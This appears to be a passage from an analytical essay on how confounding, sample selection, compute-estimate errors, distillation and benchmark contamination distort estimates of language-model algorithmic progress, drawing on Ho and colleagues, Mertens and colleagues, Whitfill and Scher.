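| 0.95 | 3.0× | 20× |
| 0.99 | 1.7× | 800× |

Collecting more models doesn't help. A larger sample shrinks the standard errors, but the estimate settles ever more tightly on the wrong value.

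In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating k within a single model family. Differences between developers still affect the paper's next step, which is to estimate how fast algorithms and data improved. That estimate is sixfold a year if they follow the most capable models, and about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, if they follow the models with the best algorithms and data for their date.

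### Is the 2024 estimate nine times too high?

Whitfill also looked for evidence of the actual error by comparing observational and experimental estimates of the exponent b. Experimenters vary the data and hold the methods fixed, so unobserved quality cannot confound their estimates. The observational estimate by Ho and colleagues is 0.04. Whitfill uses an experimental value of about 0.37, from a 2024 re-analysis of the Chinchilla experiments (DeepMind's original value was nearer 0.28). Because the rate of progress is q/b, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 cuts it by a factor of nine, from about 90% a year to 10%.

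Whitfill calls this only a first-pass argument and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch and suggest that it comes from the range of their data. Of their models with known compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in that range scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Their fit implies that loss falls with compute as a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. OpenAI researchers found almost the same exponent, 0.048, in experiments in 2020, so a low exponent is not in itself a sign of confounding.

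Whitfill's equations give another reason to think the ninefold figure is too high. Confounding changes the estimates of b and q together but does not change b × m + q. The two simulation results imply that the datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year, so m is about 0.95. With the fitted values, b × m + q is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.036 = 0.074. If the true b were 0.37, q would have to be about −0.28, which would mean that methods got much worse every year. Something other than confounding must therefore explain much of the gap between the exponents.

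The floor E is a likely cause of the gap. The experimental exponent describes how fast the loss above the floor shrinks, while the equation that Ho and colleagues prefer has no floor, so its exponent describes how fast the total loss shrinks. With the scaling-law constants from the first section and plenty of parameters, doubling a dataset of 200 billion tokens cuts the loss above the floor by 18% but the total loss by only 2.4%. An equation without a floor would need an exponent of about 0.04 to match that drop in total loss, and about 0.11 to match the drop from doubling a dataset of a billion tokens. The floor therefore explains a large part of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

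Leaving out the floor should make b and q too small in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio would be about right. If so, replacing b alone mixes numbers from two different equations. Ho and colleagues considered this explanation for the low exponents but gave it little weight, because adding a floor to their equation barely changed the exponents. The equation with a floor also gave a similar halving time, 8.8 months. But their fitted floor was about zero, so this check is not very informative.

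Whitfill's general point still holds. The confounding could be serious in either direction, and we couldn't detect it from the data that Ho and colleagues used.

### Economists have had this problem since 1944

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a production function, which relates a firm's inputs, such as labour and capital, to its output. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, trace the observation back to Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer give soil quality as one example of a hidden factor. A farmer who knows her soil is good may hire more workers, and an economist who sees only the workers and the harvest will then overestimate what an extra worker adds.

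One early remedy, from the 1950s and 1960s, is to compare each firm with itself over time. This works if the firm's hidden advantage never changes. According to Ackerberg and colleagues, the method has worked poorly in practice and often gives implausibly low estimates of capital's effect on output. One possible reason is that the hidden advantage does change. Another is that looking only at changes within a firm magnifies the effect of errors in the data. Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, complained more broadly that economists trying to escape the problem had moved to thinner and thinner slices of data and made other problems worse.

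A second remedy is to assume that firms choose their inputs to minimise costs. In the simplest production function, an input's share of costs then equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it, so researchers can calculate the effect directly from accounting data. The assumption is doubtful when firms can't adjust an input quickly. It would be risky to assume this of AI developers, who commit to data centres years ahead and are often trying to beat a rival rather than minimise this year's costs.

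In 1996, Olley and Pakes proposed a way to infer the hidden factor, a firm's productivity, from its investment. If more productive firms always invest more, given the capital they already have, researchers can use investment to control for productivity. The equivalent for AI would be to treat a developer's data centre orders as a measure of how good its methods are. But this fails if some developers respond to better methods by buying less compute, as in Whitfill's example of a leader that doesn't need to scale.

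Ackerberg and colleagues found a further problem with the method. If a firm's hiring depends only on its capital and productivity, then controlling for both leaves no variation in labour from which to estimate labour's effect. They suggest estimating this effect at a later stage, though that still requires strong assumptions about when firms choose each input and what they know at the time. The same problem would arise for AI if compute depended only on the date and the quality of a developer's methods. A researcher who measured that quality perfectly and controlled for both would have no variation in compute left from which to estimate k.

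### What developer effects remove

In their study of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues compare each developer's models with one another, much as economists compare a firm with itself. They fit

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The developer effect captures any advantage that one of the ten major developers had throughout the sample, such as better engineers or a better private dataset. A small developer would need 2.3 times more compute to match DeepSeek and about 60 times more to match Microsoft. Without developer effects, the estimated effect of compute could include some of these advantages.

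The control for hidden differences between developers is much weaker for most of the sample. Only 122 of the models come from the ten major developers. The other 687 share three constants, one each for small, medium and large developers, so hidden differences between two small developers, for example, remain in the data.

Developer effects also can't account for differences between models from the same developer, and the 41-fold spread in efficiency is among such models. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a typical model differs from its developer's average by a factor of about four, twice the spread assumed in the table above. Some of this must be noise in the scores and compute figures. The rest could rise or fall with compute. A developer that scales up the methods that did best in small tests will have its best methods in its largest models, while one that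 trains its small models on the outputs of larger ones will appear most efficient at small scale.

The regression cannot test this, because least squares always makes the remainders uncorrelated with compute within the sample, whatever the true relation. Mertens and colleagues found a hint that developers of larger models are less efficient, but it was not statistically significant. The finding is also partly circular, because overestimating the effect of compute would make developers of large models look inefficient.

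The estimates change a lot when they restrict the sample. The last column below uses their coefficients to work out how much progress all developers shared between the first and last periods:

| Sample | Models | Rise in log-odds from ten times more compute | Shared progress (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller half of models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
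| Major developers, larger half of models | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

Samples of 61 are small, and the period effects behind the 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold figures are not distinguishable from zero. Compute may also have less effect at larger scales. But confounding would also produce this instability if the link between compute and methods differs between large and small models. In any of these cases, the 7.5-fold figure is unreliable for frontier models.

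### Why a share is not the effect of an intervention

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and call it "a consequence of these models' large and increasing compute". This is a causal claim, so it is only as reliable as the estimated effect of compute. The share of the level of performance attributed to compute also depends on the amount of compute chosen as the baseline, because a logarithm has no natural zero.

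Their breakdown of the change between two frontier models avoids the second problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that the first used about 10²³·⁹ FLOP and the second about 10²⁷·⁶. This increase in compute accounts for +2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3. The remainder, −1.3, reflects that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. With the slope for large models from major developers (0.47 instead of 0.79), compute would account for only 1.7, or about two thirds of the improvement.

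GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues left out models with such estimates, the best remaining one was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%. In that case, compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that compute contributed a large part of the gain at the frontier, at least if the slope is roughly right.

Suppose a government had limited OpenAI to the compute of Llama 2 70B. Subtracting the 2.9 from GPT-4.5's log-odds gives a score of about 23%, which is lower than Llama 2 scored with the same compute and methods two years older. This is hard to believe. The calculation holds everything else about GPT-4.5 fixed, including the −1.3, but OpenAI would have chosen a recipe and data to suit the smaller budget, and perhaps moved researchers to work on efficiency. But less compute might also have left it with fewer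 experiments and worse methods. A breakdown of what happened without an intervention leaves out these responses, which are part of the intervention's effect.

### What a natural experiment would need

Whitfill suggests two ways out. One is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The other is to find an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods. The estimate is then a ratio:

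estimate of k = (effect of the instrument on capability) / (effect of the instrument on log compute)

A valid instrument must change compute substantially and be unrelated to how good developers' methods already are. It must also affect capability only through compute. Economists call this last condition the exclusion restriction, and it is usually the hardest to defend.

Suppose a shock halves the compute of some developers, and the true k is 0.17. Capability should fall by 0.17 × ln 2 = 0.118, and dividing by ln 2 recovers k. But if the affected developers respond by making training 30% more efficient, their effective compute falls by only 35%. Capability then falls by 0.073, and the estimate of k is 0.106. The 0.073 is still a fair measure of what such a shock does to capability once developers have adapted, but it doesn't measure the effect of compute with methods held fixed.

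At least one study has used an instrument with data on AI developers, though for a different question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily developers can replace compute with researchers. They related compute per employee to the price of labour relative to compute in 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Because a boom in research productivity could raise both wages and the use of compute, they used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument. They argue that wages in a developer's home region affect what it pays but not, in the short run, how its research works.

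The instrument hardly changed their results. It is strong in one of their two models, with an F-statistic of 125 (researchers usually want at least 10), and borderline in the other, with 9.9. But their regressions have a constant for each developer and none for each year, so local wages, relative prices and compute per employee could be related simply because they trend over time. Granger and Newbold demonstrated this problem with random walks. Whitfill and Wu say they are still thinking about better instruments. Local wages would also be a poor instrument for estimating how compute affects capability, because they affect how many researchers a developer can hire as well as how much compute it buys.

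### Export controls, chip shortages and power delays

US export controls on advanced chips look promising at first, because a government decided who could buy the chips. Researchers have favored the controls over other candidates, but apparently nobody has yet used them to estimate the effect of compute on capability.

The controls may not have changed compute as much as their text suggests. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which focuses on Tencent, found that major Chinese AI firms were still obtaining controlled chips, and that they were using better software to train leading models on permitted chips such as Nvidia's H20. The first finding weakens the instrument, and the second violates the exclusion restriction. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* similarly argues that working with far less computing power pushed Chinese engineers to innovate.

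An earlier policy provides better causal evidence for this kind of response. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials later dropped 18. Firms that had imported the restricted products raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to firms that had imported only the dropped ones. These were mostly not AI firms, and the rule covered many goods besides chips. But if chip controls had a similar effect on AI developers, a comparison of restricted and unrestricted developers would understate the effect of compute. If the controls instead discouraged research, they would also break the exclusion restriction, but the comparison would overstate the effect.

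The controls also targeted a single country, China, whose developers differ from American ones in funding, data and talent. The US government chose China partly because its AI industry was strong. The closest study to this question is *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference paper that relates successive restrictions on Nvidia chips to AI benchmark scores. It finds that scores rose after the restrictions, but they were also rising before, so this finding alone is weak evidence of what compute contributed. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) has a comparison group, but it measures the affected firms' financial performance rather than AI capabilities.

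Another possible natural experiment is the surprise discovery, around 2012, that graphics chips were good for training neural networks. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) uses it to study which organisations took part in AI research. It wouldn't work for studying capability, because the chips and the new methods that ran on them spread together.

A general chip shortage is of limited use for measuring the effect of compute. If it reduces everyone's compute at the same time, a researcher can't separate its effect from everything else that happened that year. The researcher has to compare developers who lost more compute with those who lost less, but suppliers are likely to favour large customers with good prospects, who may also have the best methods. A fault at one factory would be more useful if it affected only the developers who had already signed contracts for its chips.

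Delays in connecting data centres to the power grid are probably the most promising of these candidates. They affect one site at a time and depend on local permits, equipment and weather, which have little to do with how good a developer's algorithms are. But a developer can often move a run to another site or rent capacity elsewhere, in which case the delay barely changes its compute. A delay also changes more than compute. It gives researchers extra months to improve the training recipe before the run begins or, if the recipe is already final, leaves the model with older methods than others released at the same time.

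There are also only a few frontier developers, so even a valid instrument would probably give an imprecise estimate. To use power delays, a researcher would need to know how much compute each developer planned to use for a model and how much it actually used, and developers rarely publish either figure.

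## How does the choice of models distort the trend?

The records also leave out many models, and a model's chance of being included often depends on its capability or compute. This can cause selection bias, an error that arises when the way cases enter the data is related to what the researcher is studying.

Epoch AI's database, the largest public source of its kind, had 3,731 models according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Epoch AI had training compute figures for 1,429 of them (38%) and classed 1,128 (30%) as notable. Trend studies rely heavily on the notable models, which make up a little over half of those in the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

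### What makes a model notable

A model has to meet only one of the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. The right-hand column below is our own reading of what each criterion favours.

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark | Capability |
| More than a million monthly users | Capability, but also price and marketing |
| More than 5,000 citations | Influence and age, and indirectly capability |
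| Training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the costliest model's if that is greater | Compute |
| Historical significance, or equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff | Varies |

When a developer trains several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers to list the one with the most compute. It gives a study of scaling laws in board games as an example of work that doesn't qualify. The study used small models and didn't aim for record performance. These criteria make sense for a list of important models, but they tend to leave out sets of small models that differ only in compute, which are the best evidence of what compute does.

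The criteria have also changed. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't record when either changed. The definition of "frontier" varies too. *Records* uses the five models with the most compute at the time of release, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten. Two researchers who say they used the notable or frontier models may therefore have different samples.

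### Selecting on capability

This example uses nine invented models, one for each combination of three amounts of compute and three levels of method quality. Ten times more compute adds 0.4 units of capability, and so does moving up one level of method quality.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Weak methods | Average methods | Strong methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
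| 10²⁵ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With all nine models, average capability rises from 0.4 at 10²³ FLOP to 0.8 at 10²⁴ and 1.2 at 10²⁵, so a regression correctly gives 0.4 units for each tenfold increase in compute. If we include only models that score at least 0.8, one model remains at 10²³ FLOP, two at 10²⁴ and three at 10²⁵, with averages of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The estimated effect of compute then falls to 0.2 units, half its true value.

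Small models pass the threshold only with strong methods, while large ones pass with any methods. So in the sample, better methods go with less compute, although the two were unrelated among the nine. As in Whitfill's analysis, this makes algorithmic progress look too fast. Suppose methods add 0.3 units a year, the range of compute stays the same, and the threshold also rises by 0.3 a year. True progress is 10^(0.3/0.4), or 5.6-fold a year, but the selected sample gives 10^(0.3/0.2), or 32-fold. A fixed threshold would distort this estimate less, because it also flattens the trend over time and the two errors partly cancel.

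Selecting on compute is much safer. If we keep only the six models with at least 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate is still 0.4, though with less variation to estimate it from.

Combining the two kinds of rule can be worse than using either alone. Suppose a rule keeps every model that used 10²⁵ FLOP, plus any smaller one that scored at least 1.2. This leaves three models at 10²⁵ with an average score of 1.2, and one at 10²⁴ that also scores 1.2, so compute appears to have no effect. Epoch AI's criteria are similar, because a model that was expensive to train is notable whatever its score, while a cheaper one must qualify in some other way. The error should be smaller in real data, because real models cover a much wider range of compute and some criteria have little to do with capability, but nobody seems to have measured it.

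### The best of a growing number

Ho and colleagues estimated the trend of 0.55 capability units a year from models that set a record when they came out. A record can rise even if the typical model doesn't improve, because more releases mean more chances of an exceptional model.

Suppose the capabilities of new models follow a bell curve with a fixed average and a standard deviation of 0.3 units. The best of 10 models will be about 0.46 units above the average, the best of 100 about 0.75, and the best of 1,000 about 0.97. Going from 10 releases to 100 therefore raises the expected record by 0.29 units, roughly half a year of progress at the real trend of 0.55 units a year. If the number of releases took five years to grow that much, it would add about 0.06 units a year to the record, so it could explain only a small part of the trend.

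The extra attempts do raise the record, but they don't increase compute per model or improve the typical recipe. A regression on compute and date would therefore include their effect in the time trend, where it would look like algorithmic progress.

Records also favour lucky measurements. If two models are equally capable, the one whose benchmark results happen to come out higher will set the record. Ho and colleagues add slightly to this bias by using a model's highest score when it has several on the same benchmark.

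### Failures, internal models and secrets

Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists, so a training run that a developer abandons and never mentions can't appear in its data. The effect on the estimates depends on which failures are missing. If the models with weak methods are missing from every row of the table above, the estimated effect of compute stays at 0.4, and only the general level of capability looks too high. If developers hide only the failure at 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate rises to 0.49. Developers may find large failures the most embarrassing, but abandoning them also wastes the most money. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 even though, by Mertens and colleagues' estimate, it was inefficient for its compute.

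Most datasets record when a developer released a model, not when it finished training, so changes in how long developers keep models internal distort the trend. Suppose developers used to wait nine months before releasing a model and now wait three. If the wait shrank over two years, the models released in that time reflect two and a half years of training progress, and the trend looks 25% faster than it was. Longer safety testing or a decision to keep the best models in-house would make the trend look slower than it was.

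The most serious gap is in the compute figures for proprietary models. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds that frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts. The United Nations University (UNU) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also not disclosed dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest systems. The missing figures are therefore concentrated among the most capable models. Researchers must either drop these models, which leaves mainly open ones, or guess the missing figures.

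### Guessing compute, and what the errors do

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to fill the gap. If the parameters and training data are known, Epoch AI counts operations with a formula like the rule of thumb in the first section. Otherwise, it can estimate compute from the hardware used. OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by the number of seconds in a day, the chip's peak speed (125 trillion operations a second) and an assumed 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The two methods can agree well when developers publish the details. For Llama 2 70B, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the counting method gives 8.4 × 10²³.

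The third method estimates compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate the compute of models for which it is undisclosed. Using these estimates to study how compute affects capability would be circular. If a model scored well because of a better recipe, the estimate would attribute its score to compute that it never used. Epoch AI says that researchers should exclude these estimates from such studies, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

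Epoch AI also labels each record by how uncertain its figures are. At 90% confidence, a "confident" value is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is labeled "speculative" because it rests on second-hand reports.

Random errors in compute do not average out in a regression. They pull the estimated effect of compute towards zero:

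estimate of k = k × v / (v + e)

Here v is again the variance of log compute around its time trend, and e is the variance of the errors in log compute. Errors add variation in recorded compute that has no effect on capability, so each unit of recorded variation seems to have less effect. As with confounding, the improvement no longer attributed to compute is attributed to g, so algorithmic progress looks faster.

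The table applies this to the invented sample from earlier sections, where true progress is about sixfold a year. In the narrow sample, a model's compute typically differs from the trend by a factor of 2.3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95 between log compute and date. In the wide sample, the typical factor is nine.

| Error in compute (90% range) | Estimated yearly progress, narrow sample | Estimated yearly progress, wide sample |
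|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 6× |
| Factor of 3 | 63× | 9× |
| Factor of 10 | over 100,000× | 26× |
| Factor of 31 | over 10 billion× | 160× |

Even errors at the "confident" level ruin the estimate when the sample is narrow, as it is for frontier models. This is a worst case because it assumes that every model has an error of the stated size and that the errors are unrelated to true compute. Many developers of open models publish enough to calculate compute almost exactly. Still, measurement error may help explain why Ho and colleagues estimated 20-fold a year from a regression on compute and date but sixfold from the LLaMA families, whose compute is well documented.

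### Who pays for the teacher?

The usual compute figure for a distilled model, even if exact, leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, while using 3% of the compute. If BERT's training compute isn't counted, distillation cut the compute required by a factor of about 33.

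If we add BERT's own training, the total is 103% of the original compute and the saving disappears. A compromise is to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. With ten students, each would account for 10% plus its own 3%, a saving of about 7.7-fold. Which of the three numbers is appropriate depends on the question. If the teacher already exists and its outputs are available, a newcomer needs only the 3%. But someone asking how capable models would be if nobody could train larger ones has to count the teacher's compute, because distillation by itself mostly brings existing capabilities to smaller models.

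The omission can also make a one-off invention look like steady progress. If developers keep training larger teachers, their students will keep improving at a fixed size, even if the method of distillation never changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this explains most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given quality, which it estimates at about threefold a year. The same could be true of training costs, but the article doesn't measure this effect.

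It is hard to tell which models were trained with the help of a teacher model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses GPT-5 as an example of improved efficiency, because it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and does better on many benchmarks. That comparison leaves out any compute OpenAI spent on earlier models that helped produce GPT-5's training data. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI's o3 may be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. When they included the models they believed to be distilled, their central estimate fell only from sixfold to fivefold a year. This is mildly reassuring, although some of the models they never excluded may also have had teachers.

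### Scher's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year

Selection, measurement error and distillation all affect one of the highest published estimates of algorithmic progress, from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher measured what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it. Catch-up can be faster than algorithmic progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's outputs. Distilled models learn in this way, so Scher saw no need to exclude them.

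His method needs no equation for how compute affects capability. He combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, he listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Each line's slope is the rate of catch-up at that score. The median across scores was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each line was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall judgement, taking other evidence into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

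The rate varies widely between individual lines. It is about 9-fold at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, 17-fold at 30 and 30,000-fold at 45. Most lines are based on two to eight models.

The method is also unusually sensitive to errors in compute estimates, because it uses the lowest one. If twenty models used the same compute and the estimates had "likely" errors, the lowest estimate would typically be about 14 times too low. With five models, it would be about five times too low. So if the number of candidates grew from five to twenty in a year, the lowest estimate would fall almost threefold without any progress. Something like this happened in an early version of the analysis, which gave about 200-fold a year until Scher corrected the figures for a couple of models.

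Errors at the other end of a line matter too. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, almost any successor will look like a breakthrough. The extreme case is Grok 4 and GPT-5, whose fivefold difference in efficiency over one month appears to imply a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. That difference is mostly between two developers, not a gain OpenAI made in a month, so dividing it by the time between the releases makes no sense. When Scher included less certain compute figures, which added Grok 4, the rate at a score of 50 went from twofold to more than 10¹⁶-fold a year.

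Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *Rosetta Stone*, objected that inefficient models were also driving the main result. He argued that the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. He thought catching up with those models was different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that the two shouldn't be averaged together. He also thought the method was unreliable, since its results spanned so many orders of magnitude.

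Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but noted that the drop was still large for removing only two models and was probably due to Grok 3 alone. At a score of 45, where Grok 3 is the first point on the line, the rate without Grok 3 is still more than 3,000-fold a year, so Grok 3 can't be the only problem there.

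Shah had other reasons to think the estimate was too high. Later models may be better prepared for the benchmarks (discussed in the next section), and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. In Scher's own check, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute but produced about seven times as much text on the tests. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up. Scher predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

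A rate above tenfold a year therefore seems plausible for catch-up on benchmarks, but the 60-fold figure depends too much on Scher's choice of weights to be a good central estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, already uses it as the top of a range that starts at 3-fold a year, and warns that falling compute requirements could make limits on large training runs unworkable. A capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²³ after 6.3 years if requirements fell 3-fold a year, or after 1.7 years if they fell 60-fold.

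### How much can better sampling fix?

The simplest improvement is to choose models by a fixed rule that doesn't refer to capability. For example, Epoch AI compares Chinese developers with others by taking the ten models in each group with the most compute at each date, whether or not they are notable. In the nine-model example, choosing models by compute doesn't change the estimated effect of compute. But the rule can't be applied to models whose compute is unknown, and it tends to pick models whose compute Epoch AI has overestimated.

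Using complete model families corrects more of the distortion, because the sample includes every size regardless of how well it performed. This is probably the best remedy available from public records for estimating k. If a database lists only the largest model in each family, researchers have to add the smaller ones themselves. They also need a developer that publishes the whole family, which in practice limits them to open models.

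Weighting can correct for uneven coverage if the chance of inclusion is known. If a dataset includes one in five small models and every large one, each small model should count five times. But weighting can't correct for a kind of model that the dataset never includes, such as the small models with average or weak methods in the example above. Scher's weights instead give more influence to the lines he trusted more, so they reduce noise but don't correct for missing models.

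A leave-one-out check repeats the analysis without each model in turn. It takes little work and shows which results depend on a single model. In Scher's data, three models define the line at a score of 10, and removing one of them can change the rate from 70-fold to as little as 1.2-fold or as much as 10 million-fold. At a score of 20, where eight models define the line, the range is only 8-fold to 33-fold. A narrow range doesn't rule out bias, though, because removing models one at a time can't reveal an error they all share.

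The most honest way to handle undisclosed compute is to report bounds. Suppose an open model reaches some score with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later another reaches it with 10²⁴. Suppose also that a proprietary model had reached the same score at the start of that year, with compute that outsiders can place only between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The open models alone show a tenfold reduction, but if the low figure for the proprietary model is right, the least compute required fell only about threefold. The result should therefore be reported as "threefold to tenfold". In a similar case, Scher left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good compute estimate, though it reached roughly Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute.

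## How much of a rising benchmark score is preparation for the test?

Every estimate so far has used benchmark scores to measure capability. But developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. A score can rise because a model is better prepared for the test rather than more capable, and a regression will attribute that gain to compute or to algorithms, depending on which models had the most preparation.

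### Four kinds of preparation

Contamination, the crudest kind of test preparation, occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then earn points by recalling answers to problems it couldn't otherwise solve, and those points reflect no useful capability.

A developer can also train a model on the type of task in a test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add instructions or question-and-answer templates to the main training data, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking benchmark results. The resulting skill is real but can be narrow. For example, a model that has learned how multiple-choice questions work will do better on a multiple-choice chemistry test without knowing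 more chemistry.

Some training data is designed to raise the score on one benchmark, for example by imitating its problems or answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". The gain is real only to the extent that it carries over to other tasks, which may be limited. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which optimising for one coding benchmark did little to improve results on others.

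Selective reporting raises the published score without changing the model. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer who runs the test five times and publishes the best result gains 1.7 points on average. The choice of scoring rule can matter more. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents speed up programs, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.4% if three of the 32 tasks count as failures and 65.6% if they are excluded. *Accelerate Bench* publishes every run, including failed ones, so readers can check the effect of this choice. There is little evidence on how often developers pick the more flattering figure, or whether the practice has become more common.

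### How preparation distorts an attribution

If every model had the same amount of preparation for the test, all the scores would be too high, but comparisons between models would be roughly right. Those comparisons become misleading when preparation varies with release date or compute.

The table shows four invented models, one small and one large from each of two consecutive years. Without test preparation, ten times the compute adds 10 points and a year of better methods adds 5. A year of better methods therefore adds as many points as multiplying compute by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. Test preparation adds 5 points to each model that has it.

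| Which models are prepared | Old, 10²³ FLOP | Old, 10²⁴ FLOP | New, 10²³ FLOP | New, 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 3.2× |
| New models | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 10× |
| Large models | 40 | 55 | 45 | 60 | 2.2× |
| New models, and large models again | 40 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 4.6× |

In the second row, a year appears to add 10 points instead of 5, so the regression attributes the preparation to algorithmic progress. In the third row, ten times more compute appears to add 15 points, so the regression attributes the preparation to compute. When both patterns are present, the errors partly cancel in the estimated rate, but the total gain from the old small model to the new large one is 25 points, of which only 15 are real.

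Training on the test task and benchmark-targeted data probably grow mainly with release date, since developers need time to learn what raises a benchmark score. Selective reporting would inflate estimates of algorithmic progress if developers try more settings each year, and estimates of the effect of compute if the developers of the largest models also run the most tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence both that contamination has increased over time and that larger models memorise more.

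A controlled experiment supports the link with model size, at least for small models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that included varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies, or about 2% of the largest model's training text, the scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned mathematics.

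With the same number of copies of the test in the training data, loss on the test problems fell more for larger models. Even a single copy brought nearly all the models below the lowest loss that the researchers estimated any amount of compute could reach with clean data.

But training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect, and the 93-million-parameter models lost their advantage more easily than the 34-million-parameter ones. Developers now train many models on far more text than is compute-optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, so memorisation may not grow with compute among real models as it did in the basic experiment.

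### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to remove the effect of training on the test task by giving more of it to every model. They took 56 open base models (models before the later training that turns them into chatbots) and divided them at November 2023. From about that time, developers' technical reports mention practices that may amount to training on the test task. The benchmarks were MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted

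accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × newer

Here C is training compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. The variable "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Most methods in the previous sections would count it as algorithmic progress.

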